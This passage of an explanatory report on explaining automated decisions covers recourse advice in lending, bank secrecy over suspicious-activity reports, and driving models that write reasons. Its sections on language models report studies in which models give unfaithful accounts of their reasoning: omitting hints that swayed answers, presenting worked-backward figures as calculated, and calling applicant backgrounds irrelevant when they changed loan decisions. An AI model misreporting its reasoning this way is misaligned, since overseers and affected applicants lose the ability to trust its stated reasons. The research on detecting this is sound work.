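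The distance adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by a measure of how much people normally differ on that input:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k. To calculate it, the software finds the input's median value in the data, works out how far each person's value is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. This formula tends to favour advice that changes only a few inputs, which is easier to explain.

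Suppose an applicant could qualify either by earning $8,000 more or by staying in the same job for another year. At one lender, the median absolute deviation is $10,000 for income and two years for time in a job. Dividing each change by its deviation gives a distance of 0.8 for the raise and 0.5 for the extra year, so the software recommends waiting. At a second lender, incomes vary twice as much, with a deviation of $20,000. The distance for the raise falls to 0.4, so the software recommends the raise to the same applicant.

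Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such distances depend on how other people differ, not on how hard a change would be for this applicant. One person might get a raise with a phone call, while another might need years. The lender could ask applicants what they are able to change, but to give suitable advice it might need to know about their health, family and plans, which most people would not want to share with a lender.

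### Causes that make poor advice

A correct attribution can leave out useful advice. In the example of the invented lender, using one of the reference cases gave the short credit history a share of zero, so an applicant who saw only that attribution would miss one of the two ways to succeed.

Useful advice can also leave out the main cause. Suppose a scorecard takes off 30 points for a bankruptcy and 6 for having too many credit cards, and an applicant with both scores 55 when the pass mark is 60. The easiest advice to follow is to close some cards, which would raise the score to 61. But that advice omits the bankruptcy, which took off five times as many points. If the bankruptcy belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant needs to know about it far more than about the cards.

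Barocas and colleagues connect this difference to two purposes. The principal reasons in a US refusal notice work more like a justification, and should include what counted most against the applicant even if nobody could change it. A counterfactual is practical guidance, so it favours whatever is easiest to change. They worry that a counterfactual could hide that a decision depended largely on something like race, and lead the applicant to think they could control the outcome.

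A counterfactual can sometimes reveal that a decision depended on race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For the Black students in their examples, the smallest change that produced an average prediction included changing their race to white. Students can't act on that, but it is good evidence that the model used race. Wachter and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model ignored it.

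An applicant therefore needs to know both the main reasons for the decision and the available ways to succeed. One sentence can cover both for the invented lender, but a model with hundreds of inputs may require two quite different lists.

### Advice that people cannot use

Advice such as "increase your income" tells applicants what to change but not how to change it. Barocas and colleagues consider a model that uses income and time in a job. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their time in the job to zero, and may still be refused. Waiting for a raise improves both inputs, so the applicant may need a smaller raise than the advice stated. If the lender mentioned only income, applicants would have no way of knowing that changing jobs would count against them.

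Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how advice can overstate what an applicant needs to change. Their example lender adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If only one input changes, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people like this applicant save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to the balance, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is $225,000. A $25,000 raise would therefore be two and a half times what the applicant needs.

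Karimi and colleagues therefore propose that lenders recommend actions and calculate all the effects of those actions. A lender can do this exactly only if it knows how each input affects the others, which it rarely does. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and argued that counterfactuals are useful even without this knowledge, partly because applicants can use them to spot errors in their data. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as explanations, but it does not show that applicants can rely on them as instructions.

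Some applicants can do nothing to get approved. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built software for simple models that finds the easiest permitted way to reverse a rejection or proves that none exists. They tested it on data about 30,000 credit card customers, assuming that people could change their spending, payments and education but not their age or past defaults. Some models gave everyone a way to succeed, but others, including the most accurate, did not, although the differences in accuracy were small. The obstacle was an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that an old default would eventually stop counting against people.

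The people included in the training data also affect how much a refused applicant must change to succeed. In a second test, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on borrowers of all ages and another without anyone under 35, then set both to approve the same proportion of people. The typical young adult refused by the first model had to move some input by at least 14 percentiles to be approved. Under the second model, the minimum was 66 percentiles, roughly the distance from the bottom fifth of borrowers to the top fifth. A refusal letter could accurately describe a change that few people could make.

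Advice can even be harmful. Under the first model, the changes the software listed for a typical 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The software had calculated correctly, since the model had picked up an odd pattern, but no lender should send that advice. Restricting a model so that late payments can never help an applicant would prevent this particular problem.

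### When the model or the world changes

An applicant may need a year to pay off a debt, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested how much advice would still work after a model changed. One of their datasets, from the credit scoring company FICO, covers applicants for loans secured on their homes. The researchers trained neural networks, generated advice for people the networks refused, and checked it against 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions were trained on different data, and others had a different design or slightly different settings.

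The table shows results for five ways of generating advice. The size of a change is the average per input, measured in median absolute deviations.

| Method | Advice that still worked | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS, which tests small random changes to the network's settings | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE, which tests advice on 32 retrained networks | 98% | 0.92 |
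| RobX, which looks for inputs where the score is stable | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX with a stricter threshold | 100% | 1.37 |

Nearly half of the advice from the first method failed, although even the largest kinds of model change altered only about 5% of the networks' predictions on average across the study's four datasets. This is probably because the nearest approval is by definition close to the cut-off, where a small shift in the model can reverse it. The most reliable methods required people to make changes two to three times as large. APΔS seems to avoid this trade-off, but on a dataset of breast tumours only 59% of its results still held after the model changed, so a lender should not assume that it would work equally well on other data. Kostrzewa and Zięba also did not test whether anyone could make the suggested changes.

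Lenders often have several models to choose from that are about equally accurate, but advice based on one can fail under another. *ElliCE* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that searches for advice that works across all such models. Such advice would also help applicants if the lender switched from one of these models to another.

Even if the model stays fixed, advice can fail because the applicant's circumstances change. An applicant might spend a year reducing their debts while rising interest rates increase the payments on what they still owe. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated people whose circumstances followed a trend while the model stayed the same. The stronger the trend, the more often advice failed, even when it came from methods designed to tolerate uncertainty. The researchers propose basing advice on a forecast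 of the applicant's situation when the action takes effect, which helps only if the forecast is good.

A lender could instead promise to honour its advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest a contract under which a person who makes the stated change within a set period gets the loan, whatever the current model predicts. The lender would then bear the risk that its model changes, and would have a reason to advise carefully. It would also have to lend to some people it had since judged to be poor risks, so it would probably want a short deadline and a condition that the applicant's other circumstances had not worsened.

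### Changing the score without changing the risk

Such a promise would cost the lender money if applicants could meet its terms without becoming more likely to repay. If a lender announces that it requires $5,000 in savings, an applicant can borrow the money from a relative, show the lender a bank statement and return the money the next day.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game. One player designs the decision rule, and the other learns about it and changes their inputs if the result is worth the effort or expense. The designer wants to judge people correctly on their original inputs, so plans for these changes. A lender that wants applicants to have $5,000, but expects them to borrow up to $2,000 of it, could require $7,000. This would exclude honest applicants who have $5,000 and no relative to borrow from.

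Researchers distinguish gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome, from improvement, which changes both. Ustun and colleagues' software included getting a telephone in one of the sets of changes it listed for the German loan data. Telephone owners may have repaid more often, but buying a telephone is unlikely to make anyone repay.

The usual reply to lenders who fear gaming is that they can safely disclose inputs that affect a person's real ability to repay. Someone who pays off $10,000 of debt to satisfy a lender does have lower monthly payments. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) give this reply some support in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They point out that advice can stop working when many people follow it. If employers favour programmers who are active on the code-sharing site GitHub, and advise rejected applicants to be more active there, some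 will use software to generate activity. Activity then no longer indicates skill, so the next version of the hiring model gives it no weight and rejects the people who followed the advice.

König and colleagues simulated this with several kinds of invented data and with real data on college grades. Among people in the college data who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice, retraining reduced the acceptance rate by nearly 80 percentage points. Advice that recommended only changes to causes of success worked as well after retraining as before. The researchers deliberately made the other inputs easier to change, so the test shows what can happen when gaming is easy but not how often it happens.

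They also found an exception, where advice to change a real cause of success can fail even though nobody cheats. In one of their examples, 55% of people with a degree are qualified for a job, and a model accepts applicants whose estimated chance of being qualified is at least 50%. It rejects a group without degrees and advises them to get one. A degree does help, but these people tend to work less independently, which is not among the model's inputs, and only about 18% of them are qualified even after graduating. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

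Even so, the fear of gaming is a weak reason to leave income, debts or missed payments out of an explanation, since lenders can usually verify them and they are hard to fake. It is a better reason to leave out inputs like telephone ownership. But determined applicants will often discover those inputs anyway, while honest ones won't, so a lender might do better to stop using them.

### How much explanations reveal about a model

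Lenders also worry that competitors could reconstruct a model from its explanations. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations that consist of gradients, which measure how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. If a model simply multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, its gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals almost the whole formula.

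Neural networks take more work. Milli and colleagues studied simple networks whose inputs feed into one layer of h units. The gradient stays the same across a region of possible inputs and jumps when a unit switches on or off. Their method searches along a line for these jumps and can recover the units one by one. The number of requests it needs grows roughly in proportion to h, however many inputs the network has. With scores alone, the number would also grow with the number of inputs. In experiments on image-recognition networks, using gradients also greatly reduced the number of requests.

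A refused applicant doesn't receive gradients and can't choose which inputs to submit, so one letter reveals little about a complex model. A counterfactual reveals more than a bare refusal because it identifies a point close to the line between refusal and approval. With enough counterfactuals, someone could trace much of that line, and *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses how to rebuild a model this way. People may also pool their results. Ustun and colleagues mention an attempt in Germany to work out SCHUFA's credit score from volunteers' data. They suggest calculating how many pieces of advice someone would need to reconstruct a model, so that a lender could set a limit based on evidence.

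Applicants know their own lives, so Barocas and colleagues see advantages in giving them several options or an online tool for trying out changes. This is also the riskiest form of advice for lenders, because each option or trial reveals a bit more about the model. A lender that gives only one piece of advice may choose it in its own interest. For example, it could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that paying off a debt first would lead to a much cheaper one.

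Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Such a duty would address the problem of the expensive loan more directly than more disclosure would, but it would be a big change for lenders, who make money from the people they would be advising.

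### When a bank may not say why

Gaming is much more serious when the customer may be a criminal. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and because the threshold is public, some people split large sums into smaller deposits to avoid a report. Congress made this a crime in 1986. Banks try to keep their other warning signs secret, since a money launderer who learned why a bank had blocked one payment could disguise the next.

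The law often requires secrecy about the suspicion as well. A US bank that suspects money laundering must generally file a suspicious activity report and may not tell the customer about it. In the UK, a bank employee who tips off a customer about a report can go to prison for up to two years if the tip-off is likely to harm an investigation. EU law has a similar ban. A warning would give a guilty customer time to move the money and destroy evidence.

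Banks can be more open when they suspect that someone is stealing from a customer, and they usually contact the customer to ask whether a payment is genuine. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay suspicious payments for up to four business days, but they must tell the customer why and what information would help, unless the law forbids it.

Even when the customer is the suspect, some banks disclose less than the bans allow. The US rules protect the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying transactions. A bank can ask a customer where a $40,000 deposit came from and look at the contract for the car they say they sold. Closing the account without explanation may be cheaper, though, and feel safer.

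Even a good detection system may well flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, and its system flags 90% of the launderers and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 launderers and 9,990 innocent people, so about eleven of every twelve people flagged would be innocent. Human reviewers dismiss many such alerts, but they can also make mistakes. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, found that 19 US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 reports. At the typical bank, only about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. This shows that a report alone would be a weak basis for punishing someone, though a lack of follow-up does not prove that a customer was innocent.

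An account closure can feel like a punishment. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 on customers who suddenly could not pay their bills, waited weeks for their own money, or had trouble paying their employees. In the UK, a bank can also record suspected fraud in a database run by Cifas. The entry can stay there for up to six years and lead other banks to turn the person away. Someone who doesn't know what the bank suspects cannot produce the document that would clear them.

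The businessman Jayesh Shah sued HSBC after it delayed several of his payments in 2006 and 2007 and refused to explain. He claimed losses of more than $300 million, saying that the authorities in Zimbabwe had heard that the bank suspected him and had seized his investments. In 2012 an English court ruled for the bank after hearing evidence from the officer who had reported him. So a court can examine a suspicion years later, when secrecy matters less. But under English law the bank's suspicion must be genuine but need not be reasonable, and few customers could afford such a case.

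Newer rules require more explanation but keep an exception for suspected crime. UK banks that close an account opened since 28 April 2026 must generally give 90 days' notice and specific reasons. From July 2027, EU rules will require meaningful human involvement when a bank uses AI to decide whether to reject or drop a customer on money-laundering grounds. The customer will be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. As banks get better at explaining ordinary closures, an unexplained closure will look more like a sign that the bank has filed a report.

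Third-party review avoids some of this difficulty, because the reviewer can see evidence that the customer is not allowed to see. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service already works partly this way. It is free for consumers, can accept a bank's evidence in confidence, and can order the bank to pay compensation or have a Cifas entry removed. Data protection authorities could check whether a bank has confused two people with the same name, and have the error corrected without revealing whether there was a report.

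The reviewer still needs the customer's explanation. Asking only about the suspicious payment could reveal what the bank suspects, so the reviewer could ask for records of a dozen payments, including that one. An innocent customer could then supply the missing contract without knowing which payment had raised suspicion.

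## Can a model that reasons in words explain its own decisions?

An auditor who wants to know why a neural network refused someone a loan has to experiment on it. With a language model, such experiments seem unnecessary, because the model can write out reasons before it answers. It might write that an applicant's debts are high, the credit history is short and the combination is risky, and then refuse the loan. A lender could copy these reasons into a letter, and a driverless car built on such a model could read its reasons to a passenger.

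A language model's reasoning trace is the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. The model writes one small piece at a time, and everything written so far becomes part of the input for the next piece. The trace can therefore influence the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation. In a long calculation, for example, the model can use intermediate results it has already written down.

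A model's reasoning trace may omit some of what influenced its answer. Each new piece of text also depends on the whole prompt and on a vast number of internal calculations that never appear in words. Models learn from human writing what good reasons look like, and developers often then reward them for correct answers, which a model can give without accurately describing how it reached them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well, but also that a model may keep writing long after its answer is settled. A model can easily choose between "approve" and "refuse" without writing out its reasoning, so traces may be especially unreliable for loan decisions.

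### Hints that traces leave out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons for that answer without mentioning the pattern. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this idea in 2025 to measure how often reasoning traces are faithful. They asked models each question with and without a hint. If a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, a faithful trace should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, although both models were trained to reason at length.

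In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces mentioned them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The number of parameters a model used had little effect on the rate, and the kind of hint had a much larger one.

| What the hint said | Traces that mentioned it |
|---|---|
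| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 result, but this is poor evidence of progress. Young used blunter hints and defined mentioning them more broadly, and the company may have updated the model in the meantime. Comparisons within the 2026 test are fairer. DeepSeek's newer model scored 89.9% against R1's 74.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% against 56.3% for its older QwQ-32B. Traces may well have become more faithful, but two pairs of models are limited evidence. The scores also depend heavily on how the traces are marked. A second marking method gave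 Qwen3.5-27B 98.9%, and that 30.6-point difference is larger than the gap between the old and new models in either pair.

People who receive a decision may not see the trace, since many products show only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, hint-related words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A lender that kept only the final answer would therefore discard the more informative text.

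These hints were also easy to mention because each one was an explicit statement about the right answer. An applicant's name or neighbourhood may influence a loan decision much less visibly.

### Following the calculation inside a model

Researchers can sometimes study the model's internal activity instead of relying on the text it writes. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two calculations running side by side. One estimated the total, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

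That explanation describes a correct way to add and leads to the correct answer, so checking the arithmetic could not have shown that the model had used a different method. The model had learned to add and to explain addition from different examples, and nothing in its training had required its explanation to match its method.

The same study found a similar problem in a trace written before the answer. The researchers gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it and suggested that the answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by five, so the model worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8 and presented it as something it had calculated.

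This kind of research can expose a false account, but it is not yet a routine way to explain decisions. The researchers studied a simplified copy of the model's calculations, then altered parts of the real model to check their findings. They estimated that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Loan decisions and unmentioned traits

Bowen and co-authors turned 1,000 real US mortgage records into 6,000 experimental applications by varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, recommended refusing Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to use no bias largely removed this gap.

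*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications to test whether a lender could catch such a bias by reading the model's reasons. One language model read a sample of the applications and listed traits that might matter. Software then produced two versions of each application that were meant to differ in only one trait, and seven models decided on both. When the decision changed, another model checked whether the written reasoning had cited the trait as a reason.

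Five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, mostly without citing gender. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of ethnic minorities 6 points more often and members of minority religions 3.7 points more often. Three models favoured applicants who seemed fluent in English.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. It treated the applicant's debt relative to income as a decisive problem in the reasoning trace for the refusal, but said in the trace for the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same problem. A compliance officer who read only one trace would find it convincing and have no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision. When decisions changed with the applicant's religion, only 12.4% of the responses mentioned religion as a factor.

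These biases ran in the opposite direction from the one Bowen and co-authors found, so a lender cannot assume which group a model will favour. Some of the effects may come from other differences that the software accidentally introduced between the two versions. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model check for such differences, and it rejected 42% of the proposed traits.

The test was lenient in that it counted a trait as cited even if the model dismissed it in its trace. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, in one case adding that they were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did change the decision, that statement is false, which is worse than not mentioning the background, yet the test would not list it as an unmentioned bias.

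Training a model to reason did not seem to help either. On loan applications, QwQ-32B had the same number of unmentioned biases as a related model without that training.

A US refusal notice based on the first religious trace would probably cite the applicant's debts. The debts were in the application and the model may well have used them, but an applicant with the same debts and a different religion got the loan. The two decisions together would be much better evidence of different treatment than either trace, but a court would still have to decide whether a model's response to one sentence amounts to intentional discrimination by the lender.

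### Reasons that change with the neighbourhood

Race can also enter a decision through an address. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and made a second version of each, which moved the applicant to a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area. Four small language models then decided on 8,373 pairs and chose reasons from the nine standard codes that US lenders report to regulators.

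Three of the four models refused the originals more often than the copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, approved the two versions at almost the same rate, so an audit of its approval rates would have found very little, but its reasons for refusal differed. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, when it refused both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the copy. It cited "other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies. An applicant who receives "other" has nothing to correct or dispute, and that reason would not meet Regulation B's requirement for specific reasons.

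Some of the stated reasons had no basis in the application. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for applicants from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia (52.6% against 45.9%), though the prompt contained no credit histories. Llama-3.1-8B cited inadequate collateral more often for the original versions, though the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both.

Instructions to be fair did not reliably help. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but the model began citing credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods. Telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap to 14.1 points. After a general instruction to obey the law on equal credit, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer specific reasons for minority neighbourhoods and cited "other" more often, which made discrimination harder to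 detect from the reasons.

The models had to state their decision on the first line and their reasons on the second, so the reasons could not have influenced the decision. A model that wrote its reasons first might do better. The models also received no credit scores, which may have made them rely more on the neighbourhood, and the prompt format was unusual. Larger models might behave differently, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test what happens when a person reviews the result. The results still show why a lender should compare the reasons that different groups receive as well as their approval rates. The main US guidance on checking bank models excludes generative AI, so it does not describe such a test.

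Even a comparison of decisions and reasons can miss an influence too weak to change the outcome. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a way to detect such an influence in mortgage decisions, which is to restrict the model to two answers, approve or deny, and subtract its internal score for "deny" from its score for "approve". Suppose two applicants with the same finances are both approved, one by a margin of 2.0 and the other by 0.5. Their letters would be identical, but the second applicant would be closer to refusal if their finances worsened. The lender can measure this only with access to the model's internal scores, which a company selling the model may not provide.

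### From separate stages to a single network

Uber's software handled perception and planning in separate stages, so investigators of the Tempe crash could read how it had classified the pedestrian. An end-to-end system, which uses one neural network to turn camera images into a planned path, may not produce such classifications. The advantage is that developers can train the whole network to drive well without deciding in advance which categories it must use.

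Such networks often learn by imitating recordings of human drivers, which can teach them the wrong causes. Pim de Haan and co-authors described this problem, called causal confusion, in 2019. Suppose the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network may learn to brake only when it is on. If so, when the network drives by itself, the car won't brake for a pedestrian who steps out, because the light stays off until the car brakes. Removing the dashboard from the images could make the network drive better, despite giving it less information. De Haan and co-authors proposed finding the true causes by experiment, either by letting the network drive or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

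A network with this fault could still give convincing explanations. If it also learned from human commentary, it might write "braking for the pedestrian" every time a pedestrian was present and the light was on. That would explain why the human in the recording braked, but not why the network did.

In 2018, Jinkyu Kim and co-authors drew a related distinction between introspective explanations, which are based on the internal state of the network controlling the car, and rationalisations, which only justify the car's behaviour afterwards. Their controller gave more weight to some parts of each image than to others. To make explanations introspective, they trained the text generator to focus on the same parts of the image as the controller.

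This ties the words only loosely to the controller. The example explanations came from people who watched recordings of human drivers and described why the drivers acted as they did. If a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same part of the image, the text could mention the pedestrian when the controller had used the light.

### How Alpamayo-R1 connects its reasons to its path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a more recent end-to-end model that writes a short reason and then plans the car's path for the next six seconds. The model's path planner receives the text along with the camera images and the car's recent movements, so the text can influence the path, but the planner can also get the information it needs directly from the images. In some other designs, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the text and the path both come from the same visual information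 and the path does not depend on the text.

NVIDIA first trained the model on driving recordings, then on 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons. Each reason named a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and its causes. Other AI models wrote most of the reasons and people wrote the rest. Both were to identify causes using only the two seconds before the decision, so that no reason would include something the driver had not yet seen. NVIDIA also calls this kind of labelling error "causal confusion", but it is different from the dashboard problem.

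In the final stage, NVIDIA rewarded the model for giving good reasons, planning safe and smooth paths, and keeping the two consistent. Another AI model graded the reasons from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the reference text. To measure consistency, software converted the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. The model scored 1 if both speed and direction matched, and 0 otherwise.

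| Training of a small version of the model | Grade for reasons (out of 5) | Consistency of reasons and path |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Rewards for good reasons and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 |

The second row shows the risk of judging explanations by how good they sound. Rewarding the model for better reasons raised their grade considerably, but the reasons then matched the planned path less often. Adding a reward for consistency fixed this.

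Even a perfect consistency score would show only that the car's planned path matched the text. If the text is "slow down for the cyclist" and the path slows down, the score is 1 even if the network was responding to a shadow. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

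Better driving also does not prove that a model's written reasons explain its decisions. Training with written reasons improved Alpamayo-R1's path accuracy by 12% in difficult situations, which suggests that the reasons were useful. But Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after the reward stage on 200 scenes, and found that the later version often planned better paths even where its reasons had not improved or did not fit the scene.

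Asking a model directly about causes does not seem to be a good substitute. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked ten driving models and three general ones which things in a scene affected the car, which could soon affect it and which were irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. A model's score was not significantly related to how accurately it planned a path, so planning a path accurately is little reason to trust a model's account of causes.

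### Rewriting the reasons

Researchers can test whether the words affect the path by changing them and leaving the images alone. If the path depends on the text, replacing "nudge left" with "nudge right" should change the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. The table covers the three they tested on the same set of real driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 is a newer relative of the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which had not been through the reward stage. The last three columns compare each change in the path with the change caused by blanking out the cameras, after subtracting the effect of rephrasing the text.

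| Model | Path went the stated way, left or right | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 26% | 10% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 7% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | under 1% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched the decision stated in its text, so it would score well on consistency. Yet negating the stated decision hardly changed the path, while deleting the text changed it much more. The path seems to depend on there being some text in that position, but not much on what the text means.

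Alpamayo-1.5 has nearly the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of its text changed the path, but its own text predicted whether the path went left or right no better than chance. This measure may understate how well the text matches the path, because it used only where the path ended. A car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane on a right-hand bend would count as having gone right. Deleting the text had almost no effect, which suggests that the model usually chooses much the same path from the images alone.

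The researchers also edited objects out of the camera images. The new text stopped mentioning the missing object as a reason, which is encouraging. But the path didn't always follow the new text.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a stronger effect in a simulator. They repeatedly inserted text about a car ahead while Alpamayo-1.5 drove along an empty road. After about six seconds, the model had travelled 20 metres less than it did with its own text. Alpamayo-R1's response was a third to a fifth as strong, so the reward stage may have increased the text's influence. The simulated images differed from the models' training images, which probably made both models rely more on text than they would on a real street.

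Another model, ORION, produced the text that best matched its driving, but its response to the words made little sense. One of its own traces shortened the distance it planned to travel over the next three seconds by 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words of that trace into nonsense had almost the same effect, and replacing the trace with the word "depicts" repeated many times had nearly twice the effect.

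On one simulated route, Alpamayo-1.5 kept getting stuck because its written reasoning described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time. A passenger would call the original reasoning wrong because it misdescribed the road, but an engineer would find it very useful because it was probably a faithful explanation of why the car had stopped.

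A crash recorder could easily store the model's written reasoning, but an investigator should treat it as a lead to test. The investigator should rerun the model with the text changed, and again with the object cited in the text removed.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes training a neural network on reasons that are known to be true. A rule-based planner chooses a path and records the constraints, alternatives and safety checks it used. Software turns this record into text, and the network learns from the text and path together. The text gives the planner's actual reasons, but the network is a separate system and could imitate both the reasons and the driving without using one to produce the other.

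## Do explanation requirements make decisions less accurate?

A lender that cannot reliably explain a complex model could switch to an interpretable one and take its reasons directly from the formula. The usual objection is that simpler models predict less well. If so, a rule that favours them would make lenders refuse more people who would have repaid and approve more who would default. A less accurate model in a driverless car could injure someone. Researchers disagree about how often making a model explainable reduces its accuracy, and they have much better evidence for loans than for driving.

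### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict. She finds that simple methods often predict about as well as neural networks when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful facts, such as the number of missed payments. She also thinks post-hoc explanations are a poor substitute for a model that people can follow, because an explanation method that is right 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten.

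Rudin's example from lending is a 2018 competition in which FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her co-authors instead entered an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor, as a scorecard does. It won the competition's Recognition Prize, and Rudin reports that black boxes predicted no better on FICO's data. This is only one dataset, however, and FICO had already summarized each applicant's credit record in a couple of dozen meaningful measures. Rudin would expect simple models to do well on data of this kind.

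Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect the same result elsewhere. When a lender has data on a limited number of past loans, many different models may fit them almost equally well. The larger and more varied this group of good models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. She suspects that the group is often large, because very different methods tend to get similar results on the same data. The argument makes a good simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and she acknowledges that finding it can take a lot of computing power and expertise.

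Sometimes interpretability improves accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. Switching between algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, but understanding the results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved performance significantly.

Simple models also need fewer inputs, so there are fewer to get wrong. COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, has more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their record. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

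Rudin suggests two laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are for the same task. In principle, the ban could not reduce accuracy, because it applies only when an interpretable model is just as good. But someone has to look for that model, and a company that profits from selling a secret one has little reason to look hard.

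### When an audit works better than a simple model

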